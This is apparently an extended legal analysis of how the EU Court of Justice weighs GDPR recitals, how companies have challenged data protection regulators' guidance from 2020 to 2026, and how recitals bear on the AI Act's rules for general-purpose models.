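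The recital therefore confirmed the right and probably gave it its name, since Article 15(1)(h) does not contain the word "explanation". It also made the Court's conclusion easier to write and harder to challenge. It was less important here than in paragraph 66 of *SCHUFA*, where most of the required safeguards would be hard to identify without it. The WP251 guidelines had a similar supporting role. Article 12(1) already ruled out an unintelligible formula, and the guidelines helped the Court describe what a company should provide instead.

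The judgment does not mention the Parliament's failed amendment, even though the drafting history was the best argument against the right. The Court could have answered that the legislature's refusal to put an explanation in Article 22 does not settle what "meaningful information" means in Article 15, and the judgment would have been better if it had.

The judgment was foreseeable from the advocate general's opinion in *SCHUFA*, although Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls it an "unexpected resolution" of the debate. In that opinion, delivered in March 2023, Priit Pikamäe relied on the WP251 guidelines to propose that Article 15(1)(h) should cover the method of calculating a score and "the reasons for a certain result". A credit agency that had followed those guidelines since 2018 would already have been giving its customers most of what the Court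 required in 2025.

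## Other GDPR recitals in court, 2019 to 2025

The Court of Justice mostly used Recital 71 to confirm what it had already found in the GDPR's articles. It also had to decide how much weight to give five other recitals, on consent, compensation, fines, access to one's own data and the definition of personal data. The recital on fines can multiply a company's maximum fine by ten.

### Pre-ticked boxes, with and without recital 32

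In September 2013 the German online gaming company Planet49 ran a promotional lottery. Entrants typed their name and address, then saw two boxes. They had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to advertise to them by post, phone or email. A link next to it opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant did not unsubscribe from enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 itself. Planet49 had already ticked the second box, which allowed cookies that tracked the entrant's behaviour on advertisers' websites.

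A federation of consumer organisations sued. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt saw nothing wrong with the second box, because users would realise they could untick it. On further appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked for a preliminary ruling.

Planet49 ran its lottery under the old directives, which had no recital against pre-ticked boxes. But the federation wanted an order covering the company's future conduct, to which the GDPR might apply, so in *Planet49* (2019) the Court of Justice answered under both the old law and the new. The judgment is therefore unusual in answering the same question with and without recital 32.

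Under the old law the Court relied mainly on the articles. The 1995 directive defined consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes and required people to give it "unambiguously". The Court held that only active behaviour could meet those conditions, because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves a box ticked read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The drafting history supported this reading, because in 2009 the legislature had replaced a "right to refuse" cookies with a requirement that the user has "given his or her consent". The Court had concluded by paragraph 57, before discussing the GDPR, that a pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent.

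The answer was easier under the GDPR. Article 4(11) requires a "clear affirmative action", which the Court considered even stricter than the old definition. The Court cited recital 32 only after making this point, adding in paragraph 62 that the recital "expressly precludes" silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity from counting as consent.

Recital 32 therefore did not change the result. A company that told its regulator before the judgment that recitals are not binding would have been correct, but its pre-ticked boxes would still have been unlawful.

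The Court did not rule on the first box because nobody had asked it whether Planet49 could make entry to the lottery depend on consent to advertising. It therefore did not test the presumption in recital 43.

### Hurt feelings and recital 146

Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that trades in addresses, began in 2017 to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. It sold the results to organisations for targeted advertising. Using an algorithm, it inferred that one man had a high affinity with a particular party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but he found it offensive and claimed €1,000 for his upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure, in a case that reached the Court of Justice.

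The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data. The first two courts refused him compensation, and the appeal court explained that Austrian law compensates non-material harm of this kind only if it reaches a threshold of seriousness.

Article 82(1) of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement, but it does not define damage. Under recital 146, the concept should be "broadly interpreted" in a manner that "fully reflects the objectives of this Regulation". This is more an instruction to judges than a reason for the article, and under the EU's own drafting manual, recitals should not contain such instructions.

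In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice first used recital 146 in the company's favour, to support its holding that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The Court relied mainly on Article 82(1), which mentions infringement and damage separately and would not need to if one implied the other. The recital refers to damage that a person "may suffer", which suggests that damage is a possible but not automatic consequence of a breach.

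The recital then helped the claimant. The Court rejected the Austrian threshold because Article 82 does not mention one and because limiting compensation to serious harm would contradict the "broad conception" of damage that the legislature favoured. It also reasoned that courts would set the threshold at different levels, which would undermine the GDPR's aim of equal protection across the EU. Even this argument started from recital 146, under which judges should interpret damage in line with the GDPR's objectives, and the Court took those objectives from recital 10.

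The Court also took the phrase "full and effective compensation" in recital 146 to mean that claimants should be compensated in full for the damage they actually suffered, and that punitive damages are not necessary. National law determines the amount, as long as it does not make the right to compensation excessively difficult to exercise.

Recital 146 probably did change the result on the threshold for damages. Baker Tilly's *ECJ rules on GDPR claims for damages* notes that the Court departed from its advocate general on this point, so an experienced reader of the same texts had reached the opposite conclusion. Austria's Supreme Court had also considered the words "broadly interpreted" and thought they allowed it to exclude the unpleasant feelings that usually accompany a breach. That view was reasonable, because a broad concept can still have a lower limit. Without the recital, the Court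 would have had only the article's silence and the need for uniformity. Those might have been enough, but the case for a threshold would have been much stronger.

The Court added that the claimant still had to prove that his feelings amounted to non-material damage before he could win the €1,000 he sought, and it left that question to the Austrian courts.

### Whose turnover counts under recital 150

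Article 83 caps the fine for the more serious infringements at €20 million or, "in the case of an undertaking", at 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. It does not define "undertaking". According to recital 150, the word should mean "an undertaking in accordance with Articles 101 and 102 TFEU", the Treaty's main competition rules. In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can consist of several companies.

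The difference can be very large. Suppose that a subsidiary with a turnover of €50 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €5 billion:

| | Subsidiary alone | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €50 million | €5 billion |
| 4% of turnover | €2 million | €200 million |
| Fixed amount | €20 million | €20 million |
| Cap (the higher of the two) | €20 million | €200 million |

The recital makes no difference to a group with a turnover below €500 million, because 4% of its turnover is less than the fixed cap of €20 million, which applies instead. Above €500 million, every additional €100 million of group turnover raises the cap by €4 million, even if the subsidiary that broke the law hasn't grown.

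The Court first ruled on recital 150 in a dispute about another issue, involving Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company that managed a group with about 163,000 homes. The group kept tenants' identity documents and tax, social security and health insurance data in an archive with no safeguards to ensure that data it no longer needed was deleted. After an inspection in 2017, the Berlin data protection authority told the company to clean up the archive. In 2019 the authority found that the company was still waiting to move the data to a new system and fined it €14,385,000, along with 15 much smaller fines for keeping individual tenants' data.

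A Berlin court set the decision aside. It understood German law to let an authority fine a company only after attributing the infringement to an identified person, such as a director. The appeal court was unsure whether competition law's concept of an undertaking overrode this rule, because that concept makes the economic unit itself responsible for what its staff do.

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice agreed that the German rule could not stand, but it refused to base that conclusion on recital 150. The GDPR's articles already make companies directly liable for infringements by anyone acting on their behalf in the course of their business. The concept of an undertaking "has no bearing" on whether an authority may impose a fine and matters only for the amount, which is the context in which the recital mentions it.

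Within that context, however, the Court gave the recital full effect. It held that an authority "is required" to use the competition concept when it calculates a fine, although the recital says only how an undertaking "should be understood". The Court also relied on Article 83(1), which requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In its view, a fine can meet those three conditions only if it reflects the recipient's real economic capacity.

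Article 4(18) defines an "enterprise" as a natural or legal person engaged in an economic activity, which suggests a single company. The German version of the GDPR uses the same word, *Unternehmen*, there and in Article 83, so a German company could argue that the GDPR had its own definition and that recital 150 contradicted it. The Court quoted Article 4(18) among the relevant provisions but did not explain why it was irrelevant. It should have done so, and could easily have pointed to the English version, which uses "enterprise" in Article 4(18) and "undertaking" in Article 83.

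Its formal answer to the German court's first question did not mention turnover either, so there was still something for another court to ask.

### The cap and the actual fine

ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer, belongs to the Lars Larsen Group. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, its breaches involved 350,000 customers. The prosecutor recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based on the group's turnover. The lower court considered only ILVA's turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. On appeal, the High Court of Western Denmark asked the Court of Justice whether "undertaking" in Article 83, read with recital 150, has the same meaning as in competition law and, if so, whether the whole group's turnover matters when a court imposes a fine. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* reproduces both questions.

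In *ILVA* (2025), the Court confirmed that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. Noerr's *ECJ decides on upper limit for fines for data protection violations* explains that the Court also distinguished setting this maximum from setting the actual fine. The actual fine depends on the factors in Article 83(2), and the company that committed the offence still pays it. Newman (2025), in *GDPR fines must factor in a company's 'economic capacity'*, reports that authorities must also consider the subsidiary's "material economic capacity" to judge whether the fine is proportionate.

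In the Danish case, the prosecutor sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000), and the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner (about €13,000). Both are a tiny fraction of €20 million, so the cap does not explain the difference. The prosecutor had used the group's turnover to work out how much ILVA should pay, which is a separate step from setting the cap.

For the subsidiary in the example, a cap of €200 million is four times its annual turnover. A fine near that amount would put it out of business unless the parent company paid. The Court's second step is meant to prevent a disproportionate fine, but the group still matters there because *Deutsche Wohnen* also links economic capacity to the economic unit.

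A higher cap can also raise fines that stay far below it. For a breach of low seriousness, the EDPB's method sets a starting amount of up to 10% of the cap. Before any reduction for size, that is at most €2 million if the cap is based on the subsidiary alone and €20 million if it is based on the whole group. Recital 150 therefore matters even to companies that have never faced a fine near the maximum.

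Of the recitals in these cases, recital 150 had the largest financial effect. The Court might have reached the same reading without it, since "undertaking" already had a settled meaning in EU competition law. But the recital is what connects the GDPR's fines to that meaning, and the companies' best counterargument relied on an article of the GDPR. In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB had insisted on using the whole Facebook group's turnover two years before the Court confirmed that reading.

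### Recital 63 and the dentist's records

A German patient who suspected mistakes in his treatment asked his dentist for a copy of his medical records. The dentist wanted him to pay, as German law allowed. Article 15(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company or professional holds about them, and under Article 12(5) access is generally free.

The dentist could cite the first sentence of recital 63, under which people should have access to their data "in order to be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". The patient wanted evidence for a claim about his dental care and had no complaint about how the dentist processed his data.

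In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his data from his dentist. The patient did not have to give reasons for his request, and the dentist could charge only if the patient asked for the same data again. The Court's formal ruling mentions recital 63 only to hold that the duty to provide a free first copy applies even if the request has nothing to do with the reasons given in that recital. IAPP's *CJEU rules individuals have right to free copy of their personal data* concludes that a company may not ask people why they want their data.

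The reasoning is the same as in *Nilsson*. Article 15 contains no condition about purpose, and limiting it to requests made to check the lawfulness of processing would have added one. A recital can explain why the legislature created a right without listing every use that people may make of it. The limit would also have worked badly, because a patient with a claim against a dentist could simply have written that he wanted to check whether the processing was lawful.

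The ruling annoyed some of those who have to provide the copies. EDI Journal's *European Court of Justice undermines German Law* calls it problematic that the person providing treatment alone should bear the considerable effort, and complains that the Court ignored or countered valid criticisms. The objection to the cost is fair, but it is an argument for changing Article 12 or 15, and recital 63 does not mention the cost of copying.

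Recital 63 sometimes has an effect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court used the recital's later sentence on trade secrets to help weigh two interests that the articles already protected.

### Two readings of "another person"

The GDPR applies only to information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. Article 4(1) does not say who must be able to identify that person. Recital 26 requires considering the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the company or "by another person", and both sides in the leading case thought these words supported them.

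The case arose under a 2018 regulation that applies rules similar to the GDPR's to EU institutions. Its recital 16 corresponds to recital 26 of the GDPR, and the Court interprets the two regulations' definitions of personal data in the same way. The parties were the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that winds up or rescues failing banks, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection law against EU bodies.

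After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited its shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. In June 2019 it passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank's assets for this purpose. The SRB had pseudonymised these comments, replacing the name on each with a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could link to a person.

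Five complainants objected that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed that the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient of personal data. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The EDPS appealed.

At the hearing, the EDPS (2025) began its answer to the judges' question with the recital's reference to "another person". It argued that the comments were personal data no matter who received them, because the SRB held the key and could identify the people who wrote them. It also relied on the recital's statement that pseudonymised data "should be considered" information on an identifiable person if additional information could link them to someone. The EDPB supported the EDPS, warning that companies could otherwise remove data from the law's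 scope simply by sending them to someone without the key.

The SRB, with the Commission's support, argued that whether data are personal depends on who holds them and what that holder can do with them. On this view, a comment was not personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte had no realistic way of finding out who wrote it.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted the SRB's general position that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The recital's test is whether means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, given cost, time and available technology. That test would be pointless if the existence of a key somewhere always made the data personal. The Court read "another person" as covering only those who have or may have access to such means.

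The Court attached the condition that Deloitte must not be able to undo the coding or identify authors by other means, such as comparing comments with other information. If a company passes coded data to somebody who can reasonably identify the people concerned, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that sent them. This addresses much of the EDPB's objection, but companies have to judge whether each recipient can reasonably identify people, which is difficult.

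A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* notes that data protection lawyers had followed the case closely. The EDPS won on the privacy statement, although another part of the judgment had gone against it. The regulation requires an institution to name recipients "at the time when personal data are obtained". At that time the SRB held the comments and could identify every author. Whether Deloitte could later identify them was irrelevant, because people need to know about recipients when they decide whether to hand over their data. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back to it to consider the SRB's remaining argument, on good administration.

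Recital 16 therefore shaped the rule on who must be able to identify a person, where the article gave little guidance, but it did not decide whether the SRB had to name Deloitte. Even on the first point, the Court had to choose between two of the recital's sentences. Read alone, the sentence about additional information favours the EDPS and the one about reasonably likely means favours the SRB, so lawyers could not have confidently predicted the outcome from the recital.

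In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle more of this in the GDPR itself, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its draft addition to Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means the organisation itself is reasonably likely to use. This is close to the position the Commission had supported in court, and it omits the recital's words "or by another person". In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged the Parliament and the Council, which both had to approve the change, to reject it. If the change became law, the disputed recital wording would matter much less, because a binding article would address the point.

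### When a recital made a difference

| Recital | Article | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, pre-ticked boxes (*Planet49*) | 4(11) | Followed, but the result was the same without it | The article already required a clear affirmative action |
| 146, broad concept of damage (*Österreichische Post*) | 82(1) | Followed; probably decisive against the Austrian threshold | The article does not define damage |
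| 150, meaning of "undertaking" (*Deutsche Wohnen*, *ILVA*) | 83(4) to (6) | Followed for the cap, but irrelevant to liability | Article 83 does not define an undertaking, whereas other articles settle who is liable |
| 63, purpose of access (*FT v DW*) | 12(5) and 15(3) | Could not limit the right to a free copy | The articles set no condition about purpose |
| 26, means of identification (*EDPS v SRB*, on the equivalent recital 16) | 4(1) | Supported a test that depends on who holds the data; did not decide the duty to name recipients | The article does not say who must be able to identify the person, but the duty to name recipients applies at collection |

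A recital has the most influence when an article uses an important word without defining it, and almost none when it would add a condition to a right that the article grants without one. The older farm cases fit this pattern well. It also explains why the Court could use recital 71 to interpret "suitable measures" in *SCHUFA*.

The wording of the article predicts the results better than a preference for data protection, under which the Court would follow recitals that strengthen protection and set aside those that weaken it. *Planet49*, *FT v DW* and the rulings on fines would all fit such a preference. But in *Österreichische Post* the Court also used recital 146 to require proof of damage, which defeats many claims, and in *EDPS v SRB* it used a recital to reject the regulator's broader definition of personal data. Still, six judgments are too few to rule out some preference for protection.

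It is safest for a company to assume that a recital defining a term the articles leave undefined will bind it in practice, as recital 150 did, even though the legislature wrote "should". A company that wants to refuse a request can rely very little on a recital that only explains why a right exists.

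## Legal challenges to regulators' guidance, 2020 to 2026

A company that thinks a guideline misreads the law can ignore it and contest any fine that follows, or it can ask a court to annul the guideline. Google and WhatsApp waited until they were fined, but in September 2019 nine French trade associations from advertising, online retail and publishing asked the Conseil d'État to annul CNIL's new guidelines on cookies.

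### The French ban on cookie walls

The associations objected mainly to a ban on cookie walls, which block access to a website or app for anyone who refuses cookies. Publishers use them because tracking funds content that visitors would otherwise have to buy. Under CNIL's guidelines of July 2019, consent was valid only if a person who refused would suffer no "major inconvenience". CNIL then cited the EDPB's view that cookie walls breach the GDPR. It also warned that it could punish breaches of the rules described in the guidelines.

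French courts had been willing to review influential soft law since 2016. A week before the cookie decision, the Conseil d'État simplified the test in *Groupe d'information et de soutien des immigré.e.s* (2020), usually called *GISTI*. An immigrants' rights group had challenged a border police note that advised officials to give a negative opinion on every Guinean birth certificate. The court held that people can challenge a public authority's general documents that are likely to have notable effects on anyone other than the officials who apply them. Guidelines count as having such effects. A judge should annul such a document if, for example, it misinterprets the law or lays down a new rule its author had no power to make. The group lost because the note did not stop officials from examining each application on its merits, as the law required.

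The trade associations probably did not need *GISTI* to bring their challenge. They had sued nine months before that decision, and Lallet (2020), the rapporteur public in *Association des agences conseil en communication et autres*, treated the guidelines as open to challenge under the 2016 case law. A rapporteur public is a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, much as an advocate general does at the EU Court of Justice. The simpler test in *GISTI* was more useful to later challengers, because they no longer had to fit a document into the older categories.

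Lallet's advice on the ban itself was largely an argument about recitals. No article of the GDPR prohibits cookie walls. Recital 43 contains the presumption against bundled consent, but he found no support for it in the articles, and a presumption can be rebutted. In 2017 the Working Party had called cookie walls "rarely legitimate", which is less than a ban. The EDPB wrote an absolute ban into its consent guidelines in May 2020, although the law had not changed since 2017. The European Parliament had asked for a ban on this kind of bundling during the GDPR negotiations but did not get one.

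There was even a recital on the other side. Recital 25 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive allows a website to make access to specific content conditional on accepting a cookie that serves a legitimate purpose. The legislature left it alone when it introduced the consent requirement in 2009. (Lallet also noted that Austria's Supreme Court had found an outright ban in recital 43 in 2018. He put this down to a translation error in the German version, so German-speaking readers had once again been misled by a recital that differed from the other languages, as Casa had been over its beef.)

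He would have asked in each case whether the visitor had a reasonable alternative. Under this test, a public authority with a monopoly on some procedure could not use a cookie wall, but a commercial site with competitors usually could. Losing access to one site among many is too small an annoyance to count as the "detriment" that recital 42 mentions.

The judges annulled CNIL's ban on cookie walls without adopting this reasoning. In *Association des agences-conseils en communication et autres* (2020), the Conseil d'État held that CNIL had deduced a "general and absolute" prohibition from the requirement of free consent alone, which it could not lawfully do in a soft law instrument. In its press release, the Conseil d'État (2020) stressed that it had not decided whether cookie walls are lawful.

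That ground is harder to defend than Lallet's. If the GDPR forbids every cookie wall, CNIL had only stated the law. Otherwise, it had misread the law, and the judges could have annulled the ban for that reason under *GISTI*. They did not decide whether the GDPR forbids every cookie wall, and objected instead to how categorical CNIL had been. CNIL therefore lost its general ban but could still punish individual cookie walls, and publishers still did not know which ones were allowed.

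The court annulled only the paragraph on major inconvenience. It left the next paragraph, which names cookie walls, in place because it thought CNIL had only reported the EDPB's position without adopting it. A French regulator can apparently tell companies about a European view that it could not lawfully impose in its own guidelines.

The court also upheld most of the guidelines, including the statement that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but does not mention refusing consent. The court accepted CNIL's extension of the rule to refusal because consent needs a clear affirmative act, so a person who does nothing has already refused, and because CNIL had not prescribed a particular technical method.

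CNIL adopted revised guidelines on 17 September 2020, three months after the judgment. According to the law firm Vigo Avocats (2020), the guidelines no longer banned all cookie walls, but CNIL still doubted that consent given at a cookie wall could be free and said that the lawfulness of each wall had to be assessed separately.

The guidance's sentence on refusing cookies turned out to matter more than its ban on cookie walls. In December 2021 CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It based the fines on French cookie rules and the GDPR's definition of consent, and a court had already ruled in the associations' lawsuit that CNIL's reading on this point was lawful. In September 2025 CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly because Google did not clearly tell people creating an account that they had to accept advertising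 cookies to use the service. This practice was very close to a cookie wall, and CNIL penalized it without relying on a general ban.

### Football, tennis and "purely commercial" interests

The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on legitimate interests was just as categorical, and two fines brought it before the courts. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows data to be processed without consent on this ground, which WhatsApp had also relied on. Under the guidance, published in November 2019, an interest was legitimate only if the law recognised and protected it. A purely commercial interest, such as making as much profit as possible, did not qualify, so a company with no other interest failed the test before anyone weighed its interest against the customer's.

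The Dutch authority's strict reading was difficult to reconcile with recital 47. The recital's last sentence provides that processing for direct marketing, which is a commercial interest, "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". The Working Party, to which the Dutch authority had belonged, had also taken a broader view in a 2014 opinion, treating an interest as legitimate if it was acceptable under the law. In March 2020 the European Commission wrote to the authority to object to its reading.

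VoetbalTV, a joint venture of the Dutch football association and the media company Talpa, filmed amateur matches at about 150 clubs and put them online. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €575,000 for processing the data of players, including children, without a legal basis. The authority reasoned that the company had only a commercial interest in doing so. VoetbalTV went bankrupt that autumn. In November 2020 the district court in Utrecht annulled the fine. It held that a company may pursue any interest that is not contrary to law, and that the authority could not rule out a whole category of interests in advance.

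The authority appealed. In July 2022 the Raad van State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, upheld the annulment on a narrower ground. It found that the authority had been wrong to treat VoetbalTV's interests as purely commercial, because the company had also wanted to let people watch matches from a distance and help coaches analyse them. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, and no higher court had yet ruled on the guidance's position. By then VoetbalTV had gone out of business. It blamed the investigation, but the pandemic had also stopped amateur football in the spring of 2020, so it is hard to know how much of the damage the authority caused.

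The case of the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association (KNLTB) did produce an answer. In 2018 the association sold members' data to two sponsors, a sports shop and the gambling company Nederlandse Loterij, which used it to advertise by post and telephone. The authority fined the association €525,000 in December 2019. The association challenged the fine in an Amsterdam court, which asked the Court of Justice in September 2022 whether a commercial interest could be enough to justify sharing the data.

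In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (October 2024), the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest under the GDPR, even if no law specifically provides for it, as long as it is not contrary to law. Recital 47 supported this reading, although the open word "legitimate" in Article 6(1)(f) might have been enough by itself. The case fits the pattern in the Court's other judgments on GDPR recitals. It also shows that a recital tends to prevail over a conflicting regulator's guidance, since the Dutch authority had few arguments against a text that the legislature had adopted.

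The association could still have acted unlawfully. The processing also had to be strictly necessary, and the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members beforehand whether they wanted their data to go to sponsors. The Amsterdam court would also have to consider whether people who join a tennis club reasonably expect a gambling company to receive their details, and what harm its advertising might do them. The reasonable expectations test also comes from recital 47. The association had therefore succeeded in challenging the guidance, but its challenge to the fine was still undecided.

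The guidance appeared after the tennis association had shared its data and after VoetbalTV had started filming, so neither organisation could have avoided trouble by following it. Other Dutch companies were able to follow it for almost five years. Those that followed it may have given up processing that the law allowed, and they had no decision to appeal.

### Why Meta could not sue over an opinion and WhatsApp could sue over a decision

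In November 2023 Meta raised the question behind the French cookie walls on a larger scale when it began to offer European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a monthly fee and consenting to personalised advertising. Three national authorities asked the EDPB for an opinion on this "consent or pay" model. In April 2024 the EDPB replied that large platforms would in most cases be unlikely to obtain valid consent if they offered only those two options, according to the summary in the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *The Court of Justice of the European Union rejects the claims* (2025).

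Meta asked the General Court to annul the opinion and award damages. *Meta Platforms Ireland v EDPB* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lists Meta's seven arguments, one of which was that the EDPB had introduced "a novel and incoherent obligation" that is not in the GDPR. The trade associations had made much the same complaint about CNIL and won on that point.

In April 2025 the General Court of the European Union dismissed *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* without examining Meta's argument against the Board's opinion. The court held that the opinion was not an act open to challenge, because it was advisory and bound nobody outside the Board. It also rejected Meta's claim for damages, because Meta had not shown an actual loss or a sufficiently direct link between a loss and the opinion.

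In a passage that the legal scholar Barczentewicz quotes in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, the General Court acknowledged that the opinion used words such as "should" and "should not". But it thought that the document as a whole called for careful consideration of each model and did not condemn all of them. The phrase "in most cases" thus helped to protect the EDPB from review, whereas CNIL had lost its ban because the ban was too absolute. Comparing the two cases gives regulators a good reason to hedge, even though a company designing a product would much rather have a clear rule.

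Meta appealed in July 2025. According to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025), Meta accused the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning". The judgment in *Belgium v Commission*, which held that non-binding texts cannot be challenged in an action for annulment, is a considerable obstacle to the appeal.

WhatsApp challenged the binding decision in which the EDPB had told the Irish authority to find more breaches and raise the fine. The General Court had dismissed this action as well, in December 2022, on the ground that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step. WhatsApp could contest the final Irish decision in an Irish court, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

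On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed this. Its judgment separates two questions that the General Court had run together, as the law firm De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* explains:

1. Is the act open to challenge at all? It must come from an EU body and be intended to have binding legal effects on somebody else, who need not be the company that sues. The EDPB's decision bound the Irish authority and the other authorities concerned, and it settled the disputed points for good.
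2. Is the company directly concerned? The act must change the company's own legal position and leave no discretion to whoever carries it out. The Irish authority could not depart from the findings of infringement or refuse to increase the fine, and WhatsApp had to change its contractual relationship with its users as a result.

WhatsApp also had to be individually concerned, but that was easy to show, since the decision dealt specifically with its conduct.

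Meta's action against the opinion failed at the outset because the opinion did not legally oblige any regulator to reach a particular result, however detailed it was and however closely regulators might follow it. Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, suggest that the reasoning in the WhatsApp case could extend to such opinions. That seems optimistic, because the Court relied heavily on the binding force of the decision in that case.

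Article 65(1)(c) of the GDPR provides a better argument for their conclusion. If a national authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, another authority concerned or the Commission can take the matter back to the EDPB, which then adopts a binding decision. An authority that disagrees with the opinion on "consent or pay" therefore knows that the EDPB can overrule it. But a court could still answer that the company should wait for the binding decision and challenge that under the WhatsApp judgment.

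The Court of Justice sent WhatsApp's case back to the General Court without deciding whether the EDPB was right. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026), the undecided questions include whether the shortened codes made from phone numbers are personal data, whether WhatsApp's notice breached the transparency rules, and whether the €225 million fine was justified. Seven similar actions were pending at the time, including Meta's challenge to the EDPB decision behind a €1.2 billion fine over data transfers to the United States.

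### Whether later review is enough

Barczentewicz objects to this system because the EDPB issues "theoretically non-binding guidance, which easily becomes the law in action". National authorities apply it, companies adjust their products to it, and nobody can ask the EU courts directly whether it is correct. He calls this "quasi-legislation" and expects any indirect review to be "too little, too late". WhatsApp made a related complaint after its victory, calling the EDPB an "unelected authority" in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026).

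The usual reply is that guidance escapes review only until somebody enforces it. A company can contest a fine, and the court may reject the guideline's reading of the law, as happened to the Dutch authority. A national court can also ask the Court of Justice whether the guidance is valid, the route that French banks used in *FBF v ACPR*. The reply is correct as a matter of law. Its weakness is the time that such review takes:

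| Dispute | What the challenger attacked | Ruling | Time since the text or fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL's cookie guidelines | The guidelines | Conseil d'État annuls the ban, June 2020 | 11 months |
| VoetbalTV | A €575,000 fine | First court annuls the fine, November 2020; upheld in July 2022 | 4 months; 2 years |
| KNLTB | A €525,000 fine | Court of Justice rejects the strict reading, October 2024 | Over 4 years and 9 months |
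| Meta, "consent or pay" | An EDPB opinion | General Court dismisses the action as inadmissible, April 2025 | 12 months |
| WhatsApp | An EDPB binding decision | Court of Justice allows the action to proceed, February 2026 | Over 4 years and 6 months |

The Utrecht court could hardly have acted much faster, but its decision came too late to help VoetbalTV. The tennis association needed nearly five years to get one sentence of guidance corrected. Direct review does not appear to be a quick remedy either, since WhatsApp spent more than four years establishing that it was allowed to sue.

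Delay harms only some companies, however. Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports that since 2020 the Irish authority had collected only €17.5 million (less than 0.5%) of the more than €4 billion it had imposed on large technology companies, because almost all of its completed investigations were in litigation. A company the size of Meta can afford to dispute the EDPB's view for years and keep the money in the meantime. Slow review is a much bigger problem for a small company, or for one that complies at once and so never receives a decision to contest.

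Barczentewicz also overstates how easily guidance turns into law. Few French websites added a "reject" button until CNIL fined Google and Facebook, and the Dutch courts did not defer to the Dutch authority's guidance at all. His description fits best where a regulator is ready to enforce and the company would rather comply than litigate. This is probably common among companies with cautious lawyers, but it does not describe many of the websites in the banner studies.

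The French case is the best evidence that courts can review guidance directly without much harm. The associations received a judgment nine months after they sued, and the court ordered CNIL to pay them €3,000 in costs. CNIL corrected its text within three months and published a more detailed recommendation alongside it, which suggests that allowing affected parties to challenge guidance need not stop regulators from publishing it. A single case cannot show that the same would happen in Luxembourg, where an action against an EDPB opinion could attract companies from every member state. But the French judges also upheld most of the guidance the industry had challenged, and a regulator that is confident in its interpretation might welcome a ruling before it has to defend a fine.

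## Recitals and Commission guidelines in the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules on general-purpose AI models. The Council and the Parliament added them later, largely in response to ChatGPT, and negotiators settled the main points in December 2023. Most of these rules are in Articles 51 to 55, which use terms such as "sufficiently detailed" and "adequate" that companies cannot apply without further explanation. The negotiators put some of that explanation in the recitals, and the Commission has since published more in guidelines.

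Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including testing them, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

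| Recital | What the articles leave open | What the recital adds |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" but gives no measure of it | A model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general |
| 106 | Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy but does not mention where training takes place | The duty should apply wherever the training took place |
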